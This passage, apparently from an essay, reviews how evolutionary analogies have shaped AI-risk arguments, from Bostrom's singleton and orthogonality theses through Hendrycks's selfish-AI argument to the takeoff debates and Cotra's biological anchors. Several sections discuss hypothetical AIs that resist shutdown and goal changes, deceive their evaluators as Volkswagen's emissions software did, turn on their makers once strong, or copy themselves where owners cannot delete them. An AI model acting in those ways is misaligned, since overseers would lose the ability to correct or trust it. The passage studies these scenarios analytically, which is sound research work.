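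This could happen only if collections of unconscious programs work more efficiently than conscious minds, and nobody knows whether they do. Bostrom's second scenario doesn't need that assumption, because its minds stay conscious. They do nothing except work, since those that stop for music, jokes or friendship fall behind. He suggested that people enjoy many of these things because they began as hard-to-fake displays that helped our ancestors impress mates and allies. Software minds might prove their quality with fewer resources, for instance by letting an auditor inspect them, and the displays would then be a waste.

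Suppose two groups of such minds start out equal. The workers reinvest everything and double in number each year, while the hobbyists spend a little on enjoying themselves and multiply by 1.9. After *t* years the workers outnumber the hobbyists by

(2 ÷ 1.9)ᵗ,

which is 13 to 1 after 50 years and 169 to 1 after a century. By then the hobbyists are about 0.6% of the population, but there are 10²⁸ times as many of them as at the start. Bostrom distinguished these two senses of being outcompeted. A shrinking share need not be a tragedy if the hobbyists keep what they own and there is room for everyone to grow. Once resources run out, or the workers can simply take the hobbyists' property, a shrinking share can become extinction.

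### A power without rivals

Even if careful copying kept minds from turning into pure workers by accident, somebody could still make pure workers on purpose. Bostrom therefore proposed changing which minds do well, by taxing those that only work and multiply and subsidising those that live in ways worth caring about. In the example, a tax of 5% on the workers' total resources at the end of each year would cut their multiplier from 2 to 1.9 and keep the two groups level.

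A country that imposed this tax alone would lose ground to its neighbours. Bostrom concluded that, under certain conditions, only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, as long as it had no serious rivals.

The restrained foxes had the same problem, because their greedier neighbours ate the rabbits they spared. Moravec had foreseen and welcomed much the same competition, but Bostrom wanted somebody to be able to stop it. His remedy is risky because a singleton with bad values would have no competitor to correct it. It may also be more than the problem requires, since countries already limit some competition by treaty, as with fishing quotas. But countries often cheat, and cheating would be harder to reverse if the cheaters could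 double every year.

### What competition does to wants

Robin Hanson had already asked whether evolutionary pressure would change what our descendants want, in *Evolved Preferences* (Hanson, 1997), a message to an internet mailing list. He returned to the question in December 2008 in "Evolved Desires", a blog post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). As a first approximation, he expected the future to be either a singleton or a competition between powers. If it is a competition, selection gives a forecaster a way to work out what creatures want without knowing who will design them.

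One of his examples is patience. By Hamilton's rule, a resource that a sexually reproducing animal leaves to a child is worth half as much to the animal as one it uses to reproduce itself. In a generation's time the animal will be too old to reproduce, and only such relatives will be able to use the resource. Selection should therefore favour animals that value resources half as much for each generation they have to wait. With generations of 25 years, this is a discount of

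1 − 0.5^(1/25) ≈ 2.7% a year.

A mind that makes exact copies of itself has no such reason to be impatient, so it would save more than a person does and own more in the long run.

Hanson also worked out which risks such creatures would take. If a lineage stakes everything on one coin toss in each generation, and heads multiplies its numbers by 1.8 while tails multiplies them by 0.4, its average growth is 10% per generation. But a typical pair of generations contains one head and one tail, which shrinks the lineage by 28% (1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72). If a million members each toss their own coin instead, the lineage grows by almost exactly 10% every generation. Selection should therefore produce creatures that are relaxed about risks to individuals but very cautious about risks to the whole lineage. Shulman disagreed about the caution, because he thought a lineage would value a 1% chance of controlling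 everything as much as a certain 1% share. The coin-toss argument depends on repeating the gamble, and a contest for control of everything might happen only once, so the argument doesn't refute him.

Hanson went further in a 2021 post, *On Evolved Values*. People now have a mess of habits and desires that they poorly understand, but he expects that after enough evolution our descendants will know, directly and abstractly, that they simply value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. It fits Yudkowsky's explanation that people are not like this already because their ancestors could not plan, since these descendants would be able to. Hanson is predicting where selection leads if it continues for long enough, and he gives no date.

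### Alien goals without evolution

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made an argument about machine goals that hardly used evolution. He proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A planner needs much the same skill whether it is searching for the best way to cure a disease or the best way to count the grains of sand on a beach.

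Bostrom gave several replies to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is right and then want to do it. One draws on the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was correct, a machine could learn every moral truth and carry on counting sand. Bostrom added two other possibilities so that his argument wouldn't depend on Hume. The machine might have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. He also borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who may be irrational, because he cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, but who could still plan extremely well.

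Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The paper uses evolution mainly as a contrast. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and its young, and one from a social species might also resent free-riders. An AI need not care about any of these things. In his 2008 chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky had also used evolved minds to show how narrow human experience is. The paper's case for orthogonality does not depend on evolution, however, because it rests on what planning is.

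In the later dispute about neural networks, showing that training is nothing like natural selection might therefore defeat the goals argument, but it would not affect the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is also much weaker. Bostrom noted that it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and doesn't imply that any particular goal would be easy to build in. It implies that intelligence doesn't automatically bring good values, but gives no indication of how often developers who aim for good values will fail, which the comparison with human evolution was supposed to suggest.

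Bostrom did make one claim about likelihood, that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with humanlike values. This was reasonable if programmers were going to write goals in code. It looks doubtful for language models, because they learn a great deal of humanlike behaviour from their training text and nobody has a reliable way to give one the sole goal of counting sand.

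The paper's other main idea, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, develops Omohundro's point that agents with very different goals will often pursue the same means. This thesis replaced evolution as a reason to expect machines to protect themselves. An AI whose goal extends into the future has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though it did not evolve a fear of death. The AI also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal. Bostrom thought this second reason was in a sense more fundamental, since a program that can copy itself may have no reason to protect a particular computer as long as something with the same goal keeps running.

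### Evolving an AI's values

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considers evolution as a way to give an AI its values. Natural selection has produced a creature with human values at least once, so perhaps an evolutionary algorithm could do it again. The book also reuses his and Shulman's estimate of the computing needed to repeat evolution.

Bostrom argued against using evolutionary search to give machines their goals, because the search may find something that meets the formal criteria but isn't what the designer had in mind. Superintelligence (2014) gives the example of Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without a capacitor, a part that seemed indispensable. The winning circuit looked as if it shouldn't work. It was a crude radio that used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial and amplified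 signals from nearby computers. It produced the output the researchers had asked for, but it would have been useless in another room.

The same thing could happen whether the designer wants an AI with ordinary human values, perfect morals or perfect obedience. Bostrom wrote that a criterion covering everything the designer cares about would avoid the danger, but finding such a criterion is the problem the search was meant to solve. He also objected on moral grounds that evolution involves an enormous amount of suffering and death, and that repeating it on a computer would be an atrocity if the simulated creatures were conscious.

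The oscillator and contraception are different kinds of failure. The researchers wanted a circuit that would also work elsewhere, but their score didn't measure that. Reproduction was natural selection's entire criterion, yet people still ended up wanting other things. So even a complete list of good behaviour might not be enough. A search that scores behaviour will keep a candidate that behaves perfectly in pursuit of other goals, so Bostrom's remark about a complete criterion holds only if the search can score the goals themselves. He knew of this danger, and elsewhere in the book he described an AI that cooperates while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong.

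### Selfish AIs

*Superintelligence* also returned to the outsourcing scenario of 2004, as a possible future for a world with many powerful AIs and no singleton. Sotala had already applied the idea to AIs that compete with people. He compared them to "Spiegelman's monsters", strands of viral RNA that the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues kept in test tubes in the 1960s with everything they needed to multiply. Because the strands no longer had to infect anything and shorter ones copied faster, they had lost 83% of their length after 74 transfers to fresh tubes. Sotala suggested that respect for human life and property might be a similar burden that the winning AIs would do without.

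Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave the fullest version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He applied Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AIs. AIs vary because companies adapt them to different jobs. New versions resemble old ones, since even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier data and designs. Some AIs also spread faster than others. Hendrycks concluded that natural selection will act on AIs and that only its strength is uncertain.

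That conclusion is easy to accept because it implies little. Hendrycks's own examples of things that meet the conditions include car designs and web browsers, and meeting them has not made browsers selfish. The argument therefore depends on a further claim, that selection will favour selfish AIs. Hendrycks supported this claim by comparing an AI that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught breaking it. The second can do everything the first can and sometimes more, so it should tend to earn more for its owner, and competitors will copy it.

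He then asked whether the mechanisms that make animals cooperate would protect people. Animals return favours, but people may soon have nothing to offer that an AI couldn't get more easily elsewhere. Animals also help their relatives, but AIs are not related to us. (Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards here, writing that kin selection needs a cost-benefit ratio greater than relatedness when it has to be smaller. His conclusion is still correct, because with a relatedness of zero no benefit to people would justify any cost to an AI.) If AIs favour their own kind, they will favour other AIs over people.

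Hendrycks presented this as an alternative to earlier accounts of AI risk. He thought an AI obsessed with paperclips would do badly among rivals without that obsession. In place of instrumental convergence he proposed "fitness convergence", in which AIs that can edit their own values come to value spreading themselves, because those that value anything else lose. This is close to Hanson's prediction about our descendants. Hendrycks's remedies are less drastic than a singleton, and include cooperation between countries and companies to reduce competition, and an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and people that would oppose any AI trying to seize power. He admitted that this coalition would be useless against an AI stronger than all the others combined.

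The paper uses "selfish" unusually broadly, for any behaviour that spreads an AI's information at others' expense, with or without intent. An AI that does a job well enough to leave someone unemployed can count as selfish. Hendrycks and two colleagues repeated the argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), where they also call an AI selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. Because the definition is so broad, selection is quite likely to favour selfish AIs, but it is much less clear that they will be hostile.

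### Breeding or wild competition

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, and this has made many breeds meek and obedient. Selfishness depends on who does the selecting, because blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, while breeders get the traits they select for. At present people decide which AIs to build, copy and release, so Boudry and Friederich think that domestication "may provide a better analogue".

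They conclude only that nobody has yet made a compelling case that market competition will produce selfish AIs, not that it won't. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". They define a domesticated animal as one whose reproduction people control, so an AI that an army breeds to kill would count, as fighting dogs do.

Hendrycks had anticipated part of this in an appendix. *The Selfish Machine* reports that he ignored the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. He did give that reason, but his main one was that the people who choose AIs are themselves under competitive pressure. A company that picks the most competitive AI, whatever its private preferences, produces the same result that market competition would have produced anyway. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural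 selection".

Later in the paper, Boudry and Friederich address competition by citing the history of other technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become far safer, because governments regulate airlines and passengers avoid unsafe ones. Nuclear power has also become safer. These examples show that competition need not erode safety, but not that AI will follow the same path. Hendrycks also used aviation, as an argument for regulation. A plane crash is hard to hide, whereas a customer may never learn that an AI broke the law on her behalf, and may welcome the profit.

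The two sides also disagree about how well breeders can see what they are breeding. Boudry and Friederich note that people bred animals and crops successfully for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, although they occasionally produced poisonous potatoes. But a dog doesn't know what its breeder is looking for, and an AI might. Hendrycks compared AIs to the Volkswagen cars whose software reduced their emissions only during official tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that, for this to be a Darwinian process, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. That is a fair answer to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but it is less reassuring about an AI that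 acquires a bad goal in some other way and then passes its tests, a danger they say their argument doesn't rule out.

On balance, AI development at today's companies is more like domestication than wild competition, since people still decide which models to train and release. If people do the selecting, AIs will tend to have whatever traits please those people. Bostrom's objection to evolutionary search then applies, because buyers can reward an AI for seeming honest much more easily than for being honest.

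Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AIs "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computers and money, selection could favour the most aggressive ones. They think this would be a grave danger, but they doubt that such selection would last, because a superintelligent AI would probably plan its own successors and not leave them to blind selection.

They deliberately leave instrumental convergence out of their paper. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry called natural selection a proven way to produce selfish creatures, and said that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. Selection does have the better record, having produced selfish animals for hundreds of millions of years. But it could act this way on AIs only after they had become a population that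 reproduces outside human control. If instrumental convergence holds, even a well-domesticated AI with a long-term goal has a reason to make copies of itself where its owners can't delete them.

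## Human evolution as evidence about how suddenly AI will improve, 2006 to 2026

From 2006 on, writers on AI drew a third inference from evolution, about how suddenly AI might improve. They argued that because a modest change in the brains of apes gave one species control of the planet, a modest change in an AI might quickly take it from unimpressive to overwhelming. The feasibility and goals arguments imply nothing about how much warning people will get. Warning matters because people can correct a bad trait, as breeders do, only if it appears slowly enough for them to notice.

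### The village idiot, Einstein and the atomic pile

In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) complained that the word "intelligence" makes people think of Einstein, when it should make them think of the difference between humans and lizards. He wrote that the range from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human. People who overlook this, he argued, will misjudge AI progress. An AI that improves past the level of a mouse and then a chimpanzee will still seem stupid to them, because it can't hold a conversation or write a scientific paper. Then it passes through the human range, perhaps within a month, and seems to leap from idiot to genius. Yudkowsky doubted that progress would follow this exact path, because he didn't expect a self-improving AI to improve at a steady rate.

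He also thought the leap could be real. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzees' and have about six times as much prefrontal cortex. Natural selection enlarged them gradually over millions of years, without suddenly becoming stronger when humans appeared. Yet a few tens of thousands of years ago, human intelligence seems to have passed some threshold, and people went from living in caves to building skyscrapers. Gradual brain growth can therefore lead to a sudden jump in what a species achieves.

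Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to show how a smooth process can contain a hidden threshold. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in a Chicago squash court in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission triggers, is above 1. With the 57th layer in place and the control rods far enough out, *k* reached 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. After 5,000 rounds of fission, a *k* of 1.0006 multiplies a burst of neutrons by 20, while a *k* of 0.9994 shrinks it to a twentieth. An AI that works on AI might have a similar number, the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

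The reactor shows that such a threshold is possible, but it is not evidence about how close an AI would be to one or whether the number would stay above 1 as the easy improvements ran out.

### Life and brains as turning points

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued on *Overcoming Bias* about how suddenly AI would improve. Hanson's "Evolved Desires" came out of the same exchange. Yudkowsky wanted to compare their views of the past before discussing the future, so he went back to the origin of life.

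Yudkowsky wrote in *The First World Takeover* that for about nine billion years, nothing in the universe built on earlier success. A star that burned for longer didn't pass its structure on to other stars. Then a molecule, or a ring of chemicals, began to make copies of itself. If it had a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of forming by accident and made ten billion copies, anyone examining things at random would now find the pattern once in 10²⁰ tries. But Yudkowsky thought the errors in the copies mattered far more than their number, because some of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves. This began a search that led to things, such as squirrels, that nobody who had seen only stars could have predicted.

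The human brain was his other turning point. A cat learns throughout its life, but what it learns is lost when it dies, so for hundreds of millions of years brains added little to what selection had designed. Language and writing let people build on one another's ideas. Selection takes millions of years to produce a complicated new design, but a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

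Yudkowsky also wrote a dialogue between two observers who have watched evolution but never seen an intelligent species. They disagree about some apes that have started to talk. The enthusiast's boldest forecast, which the sceptic finds absurd, is that a billion years from now brains may be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in only ten years.

But the search process itself did not change much in either case. Genes rarely alter how selection works (sex is the main exception), and scientists have not redesigned their own brains. An AI that rewrote its own program would be improving the process that produces its improvements. Yudkowsky therefore expected such an AI to be capable of more than history would suggest, though he granted that these comparisons could support only qualitative predictions.

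A reader called Tyrrell found a weakness in the comparison with the origin of life. The first replicator was a surprise because nothing before it could have led anyone to expect it. Hanson already expected brain emulations to bring about an abrupt change, so he was not in the position of the observer who had seen only stars.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson thought Yudkowsky's ideas about optimising power were too new to trust. In their exchange, he argued that anyone can invent a way of dividing up history, and that people should show that an idea works on familiar problems before applying it to remote ones. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. He preferred the economics of growth and innovation, which thousands of researchers had tested for decades.

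Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory. If changes to the search process matter most, the greatest accelerations in history should coincide with them. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago, and judged that perhaps two of them were changes of that kind. More recently, growth had sped up by roughly similar factors when humans, farming and industry arrived. Farming didn't change how people think, and writing can hardly have caused the faster growth that came with it, since few farmers could write.

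Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. He said that a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better might replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves in total, even though the design has improved. He thought farming mattered mainly because it led to writing and to specialists who could spend their lives on one subject. He then asked how Hanson, using only ideas tested before humans existed, would have foreseen human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to foresee it.

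This defence saves the theory by making it very hard to test, because nobody can measure the speed of design improvement from fossils or population figures. Hanson therefore concluded that if past changes to the search process don't coincide with past accelerations, they give little reason to expect the next change to cause one.

Hanson's other objection was about who benefits from a breakthrough. Humans left chimpanzees behind partly because species can't exchange useful genes. Ideas spread much more easily between people, so the first farmers and the first industrialists gained smaller leads. Hanson's favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use better tools to build better tools, much as a self-improving AI would. But his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never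 gained a large lead. Hanson argued that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community.

Yudkowsky answered that sharing would be harder for AIs than for people, because programs with different designs can't simply adopt each other's improvements, and a biological brain can't adopt them at all. He observed that nobody starting a new AI program could buy learned knowledge to put into it. That was a reasonable description of the field in 2008, but developers now routinely download a trained network and build on it, or train their own model on the answers of a stronger one.

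### What growing brains imply about returns

A common objection to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself is that each gain in intelligence may be harder to achieve than the last. In 2008 Yudkowsky replied that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on the human lineage, and that successive improvements of equal size don't seem to have taken exponentially longer. In the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what return an AI would get from using its intelligence to improve its intelligence, and treated human evolution as one source of evidence.

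The argument starts from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of a resting person's total. Selection should enlarge the brain until the energy needed for a little more tissue would reduce an animal's number of offspring by as much as the tissue's benefits would increase it. Brains in the human lineage roughly tripled over a few million years, so something must have kept shifting that balance. Yudkowsky's explanation was that the brain's methods of thinking kept improving, which made additional tissue more valuable. On this account, improvements in software and hardware reinforced each other, and the benefits of further improvement had not fallen sharply by the time humans evolved.

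A small model shows how much the fossils can establish. Let the benefit of a brain of size *S* be *a* ln(*S*), so that every doubling adds the same amount, and let its cost be *cS*. Selection stops enlarging the brain when the extra benefit equals the extra cost:

*a*/*S* = *c*, so *S* = *a*/*c*.

For the brain to triple, *a* must triple, *c* must fall to a third, or a smaller rise in *a* must combine with a smaller fall in *c*. Better methods of thinking would raise *a*, as would having to outwit cleverer neighbours or, as the sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue suggested, a preference for witty mates. Cooking might have lowered *c* by making food easier to digest.

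In this model, the returns to a larger brain diminish at every moment, but brain size still triples. The fossil record therefore counts against the idea that additional intelligence had stopped being useful at the level of an ape. It doesn't show that returns were rising, and it can't separate the effects of changes in the brain's software from those of changes in diet. Yudkowsky recognised that people were drawing conflicting lessons from the same history, and proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and state which curves the evidence rules out.

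### Christiano on what evolution was selecting for

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises the usual argument for a sudden jump in AI capability. Evolution started with apes no more capable than chimpanzees, and in a geologically short time their descendants had language, science and control of the world. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano accepted those facts but disputed what they imply about AI.

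His answer was that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for the abilities that make humans powerful. A chimpanzee needs to find food, avoid leopards and manage its allies. Humans would be better at some of this too, but by a much smaller margin than at building rockets. A chimpanzee with a slight gift for technology would gain almost nothing from it, and if it passed on what it learned, most of the benefit would go to other animals' descendants. A fairly simple change to a chimpanzee's brain might therefore have made it far better at accumulating culture, but selection would not have favored that change until circumstances made it advantageous.

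AI developers care about usefulness from the beginning, because customers pay for it. If a simple change would make a weak system far more useful, they should find it early. So Christiano expected AI to become useful gradually, and thought machines somewhat worse than people would be transforming the economy before better ones arrived.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates two claims. The first is that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability all along, which is plausible, though nobody can rerun evolution to test it. The second is that developers will keep pursuing whatever makes AI more capable. They do intend to, but they can also overlook simple changes. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that telling a language model to think step by step sharply raised its scores on arithmetic problems. Existing models already had this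 ability, but nobody had known to ask for it. Still, the discovery helped with some kinds of task more than others, and every rival could copy it within days, so it was a much smaller jump than the one from ape to human.

Christiano also proposed a test of who was right, which *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?* explains. Progress counts as gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual rate of about 3%, and even this gradual progress would be the fastest worldwide growth in history.

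### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, joined the argument about speed to the goals argument. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he predicted a *sharp left turn*, a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly generalise while its good behaviour does not. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Selection shaped human ancestors for life on the savannah, yet their descendants landed on the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.
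2. General abilities can therefore extend far beyond the tasks that produced them, and an AI's abilities may do so abruptly.
3. Reality corrects anyone who believes false things or makes bad plans, so a mind that starts to reason well tends to become competent in many fields.
4. Nothing in reality corrects a mind for having the wrong goals in the same way.
5. Apes ate and mated in ways that spread their genes, but when their descendants could reason about genes, they invented contraception.
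6. So when an AI's abilities leap forward, the good behaviour that its developers saw in training is likely to fail.

The abruptness matters a great deal. If an AI moved into new fields one at a time, developers could see where its behaviour went wrong and correct it before the AI moved on. If it became capable in many fields at once, the failures would appear together, in a system that might be able to resist correction. Premise 5 depends on whether training produces goals that nobody intended, which is a separate dispute. The evidence for premise 2 again comes largely from one species, and it applies to AI only if the human jump had a cause that AI development shares.

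### Learning that died with the learner

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued that the sudden rise in human abilities had a cause that AI development doesn't share. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The essay starts with the fact that Yudkowsky had noted about cats. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but on Pope's account nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, and only the slow change in their genes carries over. Humans got around this by passing part of what they learned to their children through culture.

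Pope estimated how much this released. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes

2 × 31.5 million seconds a year × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion adjustments

while evolution makes one. If only a ten-thousandth of that learning survives in culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The estimate treats one adjustment in a brain as worth at least one generation of selection, which Pope thought probable but didn't demonstrate. The factor would have to be wrong by several powers of ten, however, to change his conclusion.

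On this view, brains had been improving smoothly, and the human brain was nothing special. The improvement made little difference until learning could accumulate.

AI developers, Pope argued, never built in the same waste. They don't run millions of tiny training processes, delete what each has learned, and make one small change to the design. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, which keeps what it learns. It is true that a new model often starts from scratch, but each one uses so much more computation than its predecessors that recycling the earlier work would save little. If every generation uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier generations together come to

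1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

of the newest one, or about 11%. That leaves nothing like a factor of 100,000 for anyone to release.

Pope wrote that to repeat evolution's jump, a developer would have to build one learning process inside another and leave human values out of what the inner process learns from. The developer would also have to give the inner process billions of times more optimising power than the outer one and let it run without supervision. Researchers have tried nested learning on a small scale. In one method, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times more computation than the outer one, but later work found that almost all of the inner computation could be removed without hurting performance. Pope compared evolution to a car company whose vehicles explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, which teaches other car makers little about the safety of their fuel tanks.

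He still thought AI progress could be fast. AIs could speed up AI research, with a sharp rise around the time they contribute more than people do, or they could gather their own training data in a fast cycle of experiments. He expected both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and to let people test safety methods along the way. He considered the second route riskier because a model's values come mostly from its data, so a model that repeatedly refines its own data could end up with unexpected values.

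Pope also challenged the claim that safety methods will fail when capabilities jump. He listed eight methods for making models behave well and eleven recent advances in capability, and said he expected no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs. He made an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, since a new design could make them useless. He suggested checking pairs at random. This test works well for the small steps that developers normally take, but it can't show what happens at a much larger step, where Soares expected the trouble.

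The commenter yefreitor pointed out that humans had advanced suddenly at least twice, when they became behaviourally modern and after they took up farming. Culture existed before farming, so Pope's explanation doesn't account for the later acceleration in the same way. That acceleration might reflect the growing number of people who shared ideas, which is closer to Hanson's view.

### Mowshowitz and Kulveit

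Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected that Pope's conditions for the comparison were too strict. He argued that an AI's inner process need only be powerful enough to escape the outer one's control, not billions of times more powerful, whether or not anyone created it deliberately. He also thought Pope's two remaining routes to rapid progress closely resembled culture, because people who teach their children are preparing training data for the next generation, and an AI that improves AI research would do something similar. He saw no reason why progress shouldn't accelerate by orders of magnitude if many copies of an AI could do a human researcher's job at machine speed.

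He defended the relevance of evolution with a thought experiment. If civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people cared mostly about spreading their genes, everyone would find that reassuring about AI, so finding the opposite must be at least somewhat worrying. The logic is sound, but it doesn't settle how worried to be. Someone certain that Pope had found the cause of the human jump, and that AI lacks it, could set the human case aside, but someone only 80% sure should still give it a little weight because of the 20% chance that this is wrong.

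Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputed the cultural history itself. Animals already had many ways to pass things on besides genes, including imitation, parental teaching and lasting changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. About 10% of neurons in parts of a monkey's cortex fire both when it performs an action and when it watches another monkey do the same, which suggests substantial machinery for learning by imitation. Kulveit asked why animals had not already evolved to pass on more learning if doing so was so valuable and they had the means.

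Kulveit suggested that the decisive event may have been the start of culture as a second evolutionary process, in which people copy ideas from one another. Such a process has a threshold like Fermi's. If 100 people know a technique and each passes it on to an average of 0.9 people in the next generation, fewer than one person will know it after 50 generations. If the average is 1.1, nearly 12,000 will. A greater capacity for learning could have evolved afterwards, because there was more worth learning. Kulveit said that inferring causes from modern humans is a mistake, like explaining the origin of chihuahuas by some special loyalty in their wolf ancestors.

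A commenter replied that these ways for animals to pass on learning are weak, since a monkey can copy an action without learning why it works, and a beaver's dam doesn't lead to better dams. That seems right, and it makes a modified version of Pope's account defensible, in which animals passed on some learning but couldn't keep improving it. But this version depends on when improvements start to accumulate, so nobody can rule out a similar threshold in AI without knowing what caused the human one.

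Kulveit also noticed that AI seems to have a bottleneck like the one Pope described. GPT-4 could pick up a new idea from a user in one conversation, but it did not keep the idea for the next. Developers have partly worked around this by letting models keep written notes and by training new models on the output of old ones. But a deployed model still retains far less of what it learns than an employee does, and a good fix could produce a larger jump than Pope's calculation about training runs allows.

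### How abilities have grown so far

The record up to late 2026 looks most like Christiano's forecast. The growth in software task length that Albanie cited, about 60-fold or six doublings, was spread over many releases. The milestones that Clark listed, from the bar exam to Olympiad gold, took more than two years, so AI didn't cross the range of human intelligence, which Yudkowsky had drawn as a dot, in a month. But a smooth rise in scores is weak evidence against a threshold. Yudkowsky had always said that brains grew smoothly too, and that the jump came in what people could do with them.

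Yudkowsky made some riskier predictions in 2008, when he listed what should not happen if his analysis was right. Programmers should not be able to improve an AI smoothly to roughly human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then slightly beyond, without an intelligence explosion. Something close to this has happened in mathematics and programming. The models are still uneven and do some ordinary work worse than capable people, so the prediction hasn't clearly failed in every area, but the evidence so far counts against it.

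Yudkowsky took Hanson to be forecasting a large population of specialised AIs that would match a person's ability only collectively. He argued that humanlike skill in a difficult field would require a mind that could learn many other fields. His view has held up better, since the leading systems are general models that write programs, prove theorems and answer medical questions. Hanson has the better record on how widely advances would be shared. Several companies have models of similar strength, and competitors tend to match a new ability within months.

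These measures can't separate AI's contribution to AI research from the effects of human work and added computing power, so they don't directly test Yudkowsky's idea of feedback.

If AI's help with AI research clearly sped up progress, that would support Yudkowsky over anyone who thought AI would remain an ordinary tool. It would also fit the views of Pope, who named AI research by AIs as a route to fast progress, and Christiano, who expected machines somewhat worse than people to have large effects. Deciding between the three views would require knowing whether each increase in pace produced another at least as large, or whether the gains shrank as the easy improvements ran out.

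Even proof of such feedback would do little to support the original inference from apes, because apes did not redesign their own brains. Christiano's economic test remains undecided because world output has not yet doubled within any four-year or one-year period. No one has observed a sharp left turn either, but Soares predicted it for an AI able to threaten the world more or less on its own, so its absence in weaker systems is only slight evidence against his prediction.

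## What became of evolution in forecasts of when AI will arrive, 2020 to 2026

In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to repeat evolution, but their result hardly narrowed down when AI would arrive. In 2020, a similar estimate became part of the most influential AI forecast of its time. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, made the forecast to estimate when someone could afford to train *transformative* AI, which might raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

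In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) measured the computation needed to train transformative AI by its total FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Nobody knew how many FLOP this training would take with the methods of 2020. She therefore made six guesses, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability of being right. Each anchor was tied to something in biology.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Typical cost, FLOP | Probability |
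|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times what a brain computes by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable settings as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
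| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The neural network rows all assume a network that does about ten times as much computation per second as a human brain. The rows differ in how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but one learning to master a new profession might get it only after months.

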